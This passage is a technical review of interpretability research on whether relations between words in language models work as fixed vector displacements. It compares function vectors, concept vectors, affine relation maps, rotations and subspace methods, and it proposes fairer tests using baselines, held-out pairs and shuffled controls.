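An early function vector can also have a low cosine even if a later layer adds a displacement. Todd and colleagues contrast their vectors with the late-layer feedforward updates in GPT-2, but a function vector could select the relation early and so cause a late layer to add the displacement. To test this, researchers could add the capitals vector to prompts that contain only a country's name and record how each late feedforward output changes. If the average change over some countries matched the difference vectors of other countries, the function vector would be causing the late layers to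 add the displacement.

Function vectors can sometimes be added to and subtracted from one another. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item and subtracted the vector for copying the first. In GPT-J, the resulting vector produced the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of that task. In Llama 2 13B, the combined vector reached only 37%, compared with 73% for the extracted one, and several other combinations worked poorly in both models. So differences between tasks may be roughly parallel even where no function vector matches a difference between words.

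### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf compared how well function vectors steer a model with how well the answer can be read with the logit lens in unsteered runs. He ran his 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. He counted steering as successful if its average accuracy was above 10%, and the lens as successful if, at its best layer, the answer's first token was among the ten highest-ranked tokens for more than 10% of queries. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering succeeded in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one.

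The most striking case was naming capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88.0% and the lens 5.6%. The 88.0% is for the best of eight prompt wordings, and the average was 66.5%. More seriously, the two scores measure different things. Steering counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was checked only for the capital's first token. At the last layer, the lens is the model's own next-token prediction, so its low score there probably means that the unsteered model would have written something else first. It cannot mean that the model represented the capital internally but its unembedding vectors could not express it.

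Lens accuracy for capitals stayed low under steering, never exceeding 7.8%, although most steered runs should have ended in the right capital. Perhaps the model usually wrote another token before the capital, or the lens was scored on the wrong version of the token, such as one without a leading space. Scoring the lens at the position where the capital appears would distinguish a real dissociation from a formatting problem.

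Nadaf next trained a small neural network to read the answers from hidden states. He tested it on unseen queries, using a network trained on shuffled answers as a control. The main network recovered some answers in five of the ten cases. For capitals in Llama, it ranked the right token in its top ten 39.6% of the time at layer 2, against 12.5% for the control. Its failure in the other five cases is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it also missed answers that are easy to read. On plurals in the base version of Gemma, for example, it scored 0%, while the ordinary logit lens scored 80%.

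When Nadaf applied the unembedding vectors to each function vector, on average only 0.3% to 3.5% of its top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task, depending on the model. Vectors for plurals, past tenses and Spanish translations promoted mostly meaningless word fragments, even where steering accuracy exceeded 90%. Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J's vector promoted capitals, but effective function vectors do not generally promote correct answers. A vector that promotes almost none of the targets is unlikely to work by adding u(target) − u(source) directly.

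Later layers sometimes make the answer readable. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding the vector for an object's colour raised the lens's success from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, steering barely changed the readings for the tasks where the lens had failed. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write answer-related information in Mistral but redirect attention or feedforward processing in the other two families. He did not trace the components responsible, and the scoring problem may explain part of the difference.

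The similarity of two function vectors was also a poor predictor of how well they worked. Nadaf compared vectors for the same task from different prompt wordings and measured how well each one steered prompts with another wording. Beyond the effect of the task, the cosine between the two vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in accuracy. The vector's accuracy on its own wording was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

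### Function vectors and prompt format

A function vector can also have a low cosine with the difference vectors because much of it represents the format of the prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, translations and plurals, from three kinds of prompt: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when they came from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine of 0.90, even though most of the comparisons were between different relations.

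Two orthogonal vectors cannot both closely match the same difference vector. Their squared cosines with it sum to at most 1, so if the vector from open-ended prompts had a cosine of 0.9 with it, the vector from multiple-choice prompts could have a cosine of at most 0.44. A result from one prompt format therefore cannot establish that the relation in general is a displacement.

The high cosine between relations can also hide a match between a function vector and the difference vector. Suppose every function vector from one format is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its relation, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. A cosine of 0.90 between relations then means that the shared part accounts for 90% of the squared length. Even if the specific part were parallel to the difference vector, the cosine for the whole function vector would be only 0.32 (the square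 root of 0.1). To remove the shared part, one can subtract the average function vector of other relations in the same format before computing the cosine, and report the results with and without this step.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for attention heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. For each head, they compared its outputs on all 1,050 prompts and measured how closely the similarities followed the relation. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads were in similar layers to the heads that make up function vectors, but the two sets were largely different. In each of the four models, the five highest-ranked heads of one kind included none of the top five of the other.

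To compare the two kinds of vector, they wrote prompts with three antonym examples followed by two English-to-French translations, then added an antonym vector. Before a vector was added, Llama 3.1 70B answered the query "salty" with a 49% probability on the first token of the French translation and 2% on "sweet". The table lists the largest increase after adding each vector, in percentage points.

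| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

This is one query, but the general pattern was similar. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had more consistent effects when the formats differed. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts promoted a bracket because answers to those prompts begin with one. Such a vector could have a cosine near 0 with u(sweet) − u(salty) and still promote the token its original prompts required.

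Nadaf found that vectors transfer well between wordings. For capitals in Llama, average accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 63.2% when the wording changed. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results above, because all of his prompts were short, in English, and called for the answer itself. A vector that also represented that format would still have worked on them, whereas the French and multiple-choice prompts changed the language or form of the answer.

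Concept vectors depend less on format than function vectors do, which might make them better candidates for a displacement. However, their mean cosine within a type of question was still 0.55, and they had little effect on prompts without examples, where function vectors work well. A match between a concept vector and the difference vectors would show that the model represents the relation in a direction related to its vocabulary, but the heads that contribute most to the answer could still be using another direction.

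## Affine maps, rotations and subspaces as alternatives to a fixed displacement

A low cosine shows that a single displacement fits a relation badly, but the relation may still follow another regular map. That map might rotate every source vector by the same angle, or keep one part of each vector and discard the rest. A high cosine is also ambiguous if a simpler rule predicts the targets just as well. Fitting several kinds of map to the same pairs helps with both problems.

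### What a fixed displacement rules out

Suppose that t = s + d holds exactly for every pair, with the same d. In the country-to-language relation, Spain and Mexico have the same target, so

s(Spain) + d = t(Spanish) = s(Mexico) + d

and the two countries must have identical vectors. By the same reasoning, two targets of one source must have identical vectors. An exact displacement is therefore possible only for one-to-one relations, which may partly explain why Merullo and colleagues did not find their pattern for nationalities and languages.

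An approximate displacement can still work, because the right token only has to rank first. Adding d to the vectors for Spain and Mexico doesn't change the difference between them. If that difference is small compared with the distances between languages, both sums are still nearest to "Spanish". The cosine between difference vectors is a poor guide to whether it is small, because pairs with the same target share that target's vector. If all word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the difference vectors for Spain and Mexico would have a cosine of 0.5, like those for Chicago and Springfield. A relation that no displacement can fit exactly may therefore have a higher cosine than the relation between country and capital.

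### Affine maps

An affine map multiplies the source by a matrix before adding a vector:

t = Ws + b

The affine map Ws + b is a displacement when W is the identity matrix. Other matrices can delete part of the source. Suppose the first entry of a country's vector represents its language and the second everything else about it, so that Spain is (1, 2) and Mexico is (1, −2). If W keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero, and b is (0, 5), both countries map to (1, 5). A matrix can also swap antonyms by reversing one direction, which a displacement cannot do. But the map gives only one vector for each source, so a source with several targets remains a problem. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues, who fitted a different kind of linear map, also found high errors for one-to-many and many-to-many relations.

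Several simpler models are special cases of the affine map. The last column gives the number of values to fit for each model when the space has 4,096 dimensions.

| Model | W | b | Free values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | I | 0 | 0 |
| Class mean | 0 | average target | 4,096 |
| Displacement | I | average difference | 4,096 |
| Single rotation | any rotation | 0 | 8.4 million |
| Affine map | any matrix | any vector | 16.8 million |

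A relation can fit an affine map perfectly and still have a low concentration score. Suppose each target t equals ½s + b, where s is its source and b is a fixed vector, so each difference vector t − s is b − ½s. If the sources have length 1 and are at right angles to one another and to b, and b has length 0.25, any two difference vectors have a cosine of 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.25) = 0.2. Fournier and colleagues measured about the same value for encyclopedic relations in word2vec.

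### Extracting the map from a model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for affine maps inside a running model. Their s is the hidden state at the source's last token in a chosen layer, and their o is the final hidden state that predicts the target. The layers in between compute o from s in a complicated way, but for small changes in s, any smooth function is close to affine. The method is as follows:

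1. Run the model on a prompt about one source, with seven other examples of the relation before it.
2. Compute the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. This is W for that prompt, and b is o − Ws.
3. Repeat this for eight sources and average the results.
4. Multiply the average W by a constant (2.25 in GPT-J), because the Jacobians underestimate how much o changes. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to the model's normalisation steps.

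They tested the result in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new sources for which the map's output and the full model give the same top token. Causality is the success rate of an edit. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, they took the final state o′ from a guitarist's prompt and added

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the hidden state for Miles Davis, using an approximate inverse of W. The edit succeeds if the model then ranks "guitar" first.

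The dataset had 47 relations, and the tests included only facts the model answered correctly. In 48% of the relations, the map was faithful for a majority of the sources. On average, it was more faithful than the identity, a displacement (the mean of o − s added to each s) or a regression fitted to the same number of examples. Regression needs far more than eight pairs to determine the matrix's 16.8 million values, whereas each Jacobian supplies a complete matrix.

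The method failed on other relations that GPT-J completed accurately. The model correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no method exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation at any layer. The method tended to do worst on relations whose targets were people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such large sets of answers may be too hard to encode linearly in one layer. For the sport that an athlete plays, the map worked from source layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. It kept improving in later layers when the prompt contained only names and sports, so the late states may replace facts about the athlete with information for predicting the next word of the sentence.

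Across relations, causality and faithfulness correlated at 0.84 when the researchers chose the layer and other settings to maximize causality, and less strongly when they chose them to maximize faithfulness. The edit is good evidence that the model uses the directions in W. But b, the part of the map that most resembles a relation vector, cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the causality score doesn't test it.

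The comparison also put the displacement at a disadvantage, because s came from a middle layer and o from the last. The two layers may represent the same content in different directions, as Lombardo and colleagues' fitted map suggests. If so, a relation that is a perfect displacement in matched coordinates would fail the test, because W would have to convert one layer's coordinates into the other's. A fairer comparison would use t = As + b, with one matrix A for all relations and a separate b for each. We could reject a displacement only if a relation-specific W outperformed this model.

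### Morphology and the role of b

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) applied the method to BATS and also tested it without b. In GPT-J, Ws alone reached 90% faithfulness on 14 morphological relations, compared with 95% for the full affine map. On the other relations, Ws alone reached 40% and the full map reached 61%. Purely additive models could not reproduce morphology. Llama-7b gave similar results.

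Xia and Kalita also tested plurals and the colours of things in several languages with Llama-7b. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, Ws scored 56% and the affine map 68%. For colours, Ws scored 19%, the affine map 70%, and adding b to the source without multiplying by W 45%. They conclude that relations can be multiplicative or additive to different degrees. But there are few colours, so a constant vector that promotes the most common ones could explain much of the 45%.

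Morphological relations may have an additive part even though Ws succeeds on them without b. If every source's hidden state contains the same component μ, then Ws always contains the constant vector Wμ, which can replace b. Subtracting the average hidden state from every source before fitting would remove this constant from Ws and make b necessary. The division between W and b therefore depends on the choice of origin.

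It is surprising that addition works poorly for morphology, because inflections were the relations closest to a shared displacement in word2vec. The conflict may arise because Xia and Kalita's additive models, like the displacement in the earlier study, must also account for the change of layers. Their comparison shows that adding a vector to a middle-layer state doesn't produce the final state, but inflections could still have parallel differences between unembedding vectors.

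The matrices may be less specific to a relation than their names suggest. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the sources of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the maps for a capital city's country and a food's country both seem to extract "country of X". This overlap let them compress a collection of maps with little loss of accuracy. High faithfulness on one relation therefore does not show that W represents only that relation.

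### Relational linearity

Marconato and colleagues give a definition that avoids the change of layers. Let h(s) be the final hidden state after a text s, and h(s, q) the final hidden state after the same text followed by a question q. The model is linear for q if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text,

h(s, q) = A h(s) + a

This only has to hold for the part of the hidden state that affects the tokens of interest. They proved that, under suitable conditions, either every model with the same next-token probabilities has this property or none does. For example, if we multiply every final hidden state by an invertible matrix B, the equation still holds, with BAB⁻¹ in place of A and Ba in place of a. If A is the identity, so is BAB⁻¹, which means an exact displacement between these hidden states remains one. But the cosine between a relation vector and an unembedding difference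 can change. The theorem doesn't establish whether real models are linear for any particular question.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to test a consequence of the definition. If a model is linear for a question, a linear classifier should be able to predict the model's answer probabilities from the hidden state for the text alone. They trained such classifiers to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own probabilities (a measure of mismatch that is 0 for identical distributions). The questions were about a sentence's language, tense and truth, and about whether it states a fact or an opinion. As a control, they trained the same classifiers with the hidden states shuffled among the sentences.

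The table gives F1 scores for predicting Llama's most likely answer from its middle layer.

| Question | Possible answers | Classifier | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Truth | 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Gemma was less regular, at 0.62 for language and 0.50 for fact or opinion, which was no better than the control. It also gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence on the fact-or-opinion question. A classifier can match constant probabilities without using the hidden state, so Valer and colleagues introduced a score to flag such cases.

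In Llama, language and tense were easy to predict from early layers, while scores for the other two questions peaked in the middle layers. Rewording had little effect on most results. When the language question was asked in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese, Llama's middle-layer scores were 0.98, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97. But each wording had its own classifier, so we don't know whether one map would work for all wordings. The Jacobian method came close to the classifiers only on truth, though it used a different prompt, which sometimes biased the model towards particular answers.

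These results favour linearity but provide little evidence about displacement. The definition implies that the classifier's weights for an answer y are Aᵀu(y). Under a displacement, A is the identity, so the weights would be y's unembedding vector, leaving only a constant to fit for each answer. Comparing that restricted classifier with the full one, using final hidden states, would test the displacement directly. Choosing among 2 to 20 answers is also much easier than naming a capital.

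### Rotations

A rotation can take every source to its target even if the difference vectors point in different directions. Suppose all the vectors lie in a plane and have length 1, and the relation turns each source by 30 degrees. A source at 10 degrees goes to 40, and another at 100 degrees goes to 130. The two difference vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, even though both sources turn by the same angle. A rotation could also represent a cycle such as the days of the week, with each step a seventh of a turn. It cannot map Spain and Mexico to the same target, because a rotation preserves the distance between them.

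Freenor and Alvarez (2026), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, tested a more flexible version named RISE on sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences. These vectors have a fixed length and therefore lie on a sphere. For a sentence n and its changed version v, such as its negation, the method does the following:

1. It finds the direction and length of the shortest arc from n to v. The formula for this step is log(v) at n, which gives a flat vector whose length is the angle between them.
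2. It applies a matrix R(n) that moves n to a fixed reference point, and so expresses all the arcs in a common frame.
3. It averages the resulting vectors over the training pairs. Call the average p.
4. For a new sentence, it moves p back to that sentence with the inverse of R and follows the arc.

The angle of rotation is the same for each sentence, but the direction of rotation in the original space depends on the starting point. RISE fits about as many values as a displacement does, so comparing the two is fair in that respect.

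Freenor and Alvarez trained and tested RISE on negation, conditional phrasing and politeness across seven languages and three embedding models. They also fitted a mean difference vector adapted to the sphere and a single rotation for all sentences. The scores are cosines between predicted and actual vectors.

| Method | English grammar pairs | English sentence-meaning pairs | Transfer between languages |
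|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Single rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

RISE and the mean difference score almost the same, so these cosines give little reason to prefer rotation over addition. The single rotation scored highest on grammar but failed on transfer, as one would expect from a flexible model that overfits its training data. The best evidence for RISE is a classification test on new English sentences, about half of them negated, where RISE classified 93.0% correctly and the mean difference 87.2%.

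The high cosines are also hard to interpret without a baseline that leaves the original vector unchanged. Adding "not" leaves most of a sentence the same, so the original vector may already be close to the target. In English, RISE outscored random directions of the same length by factors of 5 to 15, but any direction typical of negated sentences should do that. Freenor and Alvarez also prove that two small RISE steps give nearly the same result in either order, and they cite this as evidence of linear structure in the models. The proof applies to any two small steps on a sphere, including random ones, so the result is a property of the method rather than the models.

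Unembedding vectors have different lengths, and rotations preserve length, so the vectors must be rescaled to a common length before testing whether a relation acts as a rotation. The result also depends on the coordinates. If R is a rotation and B is the whitening matrix, BRB⁻¹ is usually not a rotation, so a relation could be a rotation in raw coordinates but not after whitening.

### Displacements within a subspace

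A displacement may also fit well in only part of the space. Suppose each difference vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. Any two difference vectors then have a cosine of 1/10. If a transformation shrinks the unrelated parts to length 1, the cosine rises to 1/2, even though the shared part hasn't changed.

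Feucht and colleagues found evidence of this when they raised the accuracy of hidden-state analogies in Llama-2-7b from 47% to 80%. An attention head multiplies what it reads by two matrices, V and then O, so the product OV determines which information it passes on. Earlier work had identified concept heads, which copy a word's meaning, and token heads, which copy its exact form. Feucht and colleagues added up the OV matrices of 80 concept heads to make a single matrix L, then tested whether

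L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

was closer to L·Beijing than to any other transformed word in the task. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when given five examples.

A matrix built from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Either matrix worked for noun plurals, but only the token-head matrix worked for verb endings, such as "search" to "searches". For most tasks, both matrices beat one that combined every head in the model. Keeping only 256 of L's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy on the tasks that Feucht and colleagues checked, so the useful information seems to lie in a fairly small subspace.

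This is better evidence for parallel differences than most analogy results, because the words in the question remained possible answers. For vectors of equal length, a target can then score higher than its source only if the difference vectors have a cosine above 0.5, as calculated earlier. The transformed vectors may differ in length, so 0.5 is only a rough guide here. The researchers also took the heads from earlier work on copying, so they did not fit L to the analogies. L is in effect a matrix shared by all the relations, with a separate displacement for each, which is close to the fairer alternative to Hernandez and colleagues' maps.

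Some relations still failed, including the one from a letter to a word that starts with it, where each letter has many possible partners. More importantly, all these vectors are hidden states, so the result does not show that differences between unembedding vectors become parallel in some subspace. To test that, researchers could choose a subspace of the unembedding space using some relations and measure concentration and pairing consistency on others. Choosing and testing the subspace on the same pairs would be circular, since 50 pairs in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have some subspace in which their differences look parallel.

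### Comparing the models fairly

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, provide a useful starting point. They fitted an affine map to 75% of each relation's pairs and measured, on the remaining 25%, how much closer Ws + b was to the target than s was:

gain = cos(Ws + b, t) − cos(s, t)

This gain correlated strongly with a faithfulness score like Hernandez and colleagues' (0.86 to 0.90 across 28 relations in each of four models). But the formula's only baseline is the identity, which is a weak one. The gain was 0.62 even for company CEOs, the relation on which every linear method had failed in GPT-J. The targets' hidden states probably share a large component, so predicting the average target for every company might achieve much of the same gain.

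Lu and colleagues' main result also fits this explanation. They asked models about invented entities and found that models made up answers more often for relations with a higher gain. For example, one model placed a nonexistent star in Scorpius, which requires knowing that the answer should be a constellation but nothing about the star. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations (0.58 to 0.84 over 15 relations) don't establish a cause.

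A comparison should therefore include at least the identity, the class mean, the displacement, the affine map and a rotation, all fitted to the same training pairs in the same space. The choice of score also matters. In the earlier example, countries and capitals form two clusters, and each country shares a component with its own capital. The squared distance between the centres, the squared length of each shared component and the squared length of each word's own scatter are all 1. If the shared components and the scatter spread evenly over the same directions, the best affine map halves a country's deviation from the countries' centre and adds the result to the capitals' centre. The table gives the expected squared distances from the prediction for Poland.

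| Model | To Warsaw | To Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3 | 5 |
| Class mean | 2 | 2 |
| Displacement | 2 | 4 |
| Affine map | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The displacement and the class mean give predictions equally far from the right target, but of the two, only the displacement ranks Warsaw above Beijing. The affine map has the smallest error, but it separates the two capitals by less than the displacement does. The identity returns Poland's vector unchanged, so it separates the capitals as well as the displacement does if capitals are the only candidates. A comparison should therefore report both the error and the target's rank, and include the sources, such as Poland, among the candidates.

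An affine map in 4,096 dimensions can usually fit 50 training pairs exactly, even if their targets are shuffled. Scoring held-out pairs exposes this overfitting, but fitting the map still requires a way to choose among the many matrices that match the training data. Lu and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the matrix W. As the penalty grows, W shrinks to zero and the model predicts the class mean for every input. Penalising the size of W − I would instead shrink the map towards a fixed displacement. With few pairs, the choice of penalty may determine which simple model appears to perform better, so it is best to try both and choose their strengths within the training set.

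Many-to-one relations need a stricter split between training and test pairs. If (Spain, Spanish) is in the training set and (Mexico, Spanish) is held out, a map can do well by sending Spanish-speaking countries to a target from the training set. Holding out every pair with the target "Spanish" tests whether the map can reach a new target. Each fitted map should also be applied to the sources of other relations, as in Christ and colleagues' test, to check that it is specific to its own relation.

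Shuffling which target word is paired with each source word does not change the average difference between them, so the displacement stays the same. An affine map can learn from the pairing, so training it on shuffled pairs should make it do worse on correctly paired held-out words. If it does no worse, its success probably comes from what the target words have in common rather than from the pairing.

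These results make the original cosine easier to interpret. If the class mean ranks held-out targets as well as the displacement does, a high cosine probably reflects the two clusters. If an affine map or a rotation clearly beats the displacement on held-out pairs, a low cosine means that the relation has a different form. If no model beats its shuffled version, there is no sign of a regular relation in that space. If the displacement predicts held-out targets as well as the more flexible models do, even a modest cosine supports the displacement, because the remaining variation between difference vectors is mostly variation that none of the models can predict.
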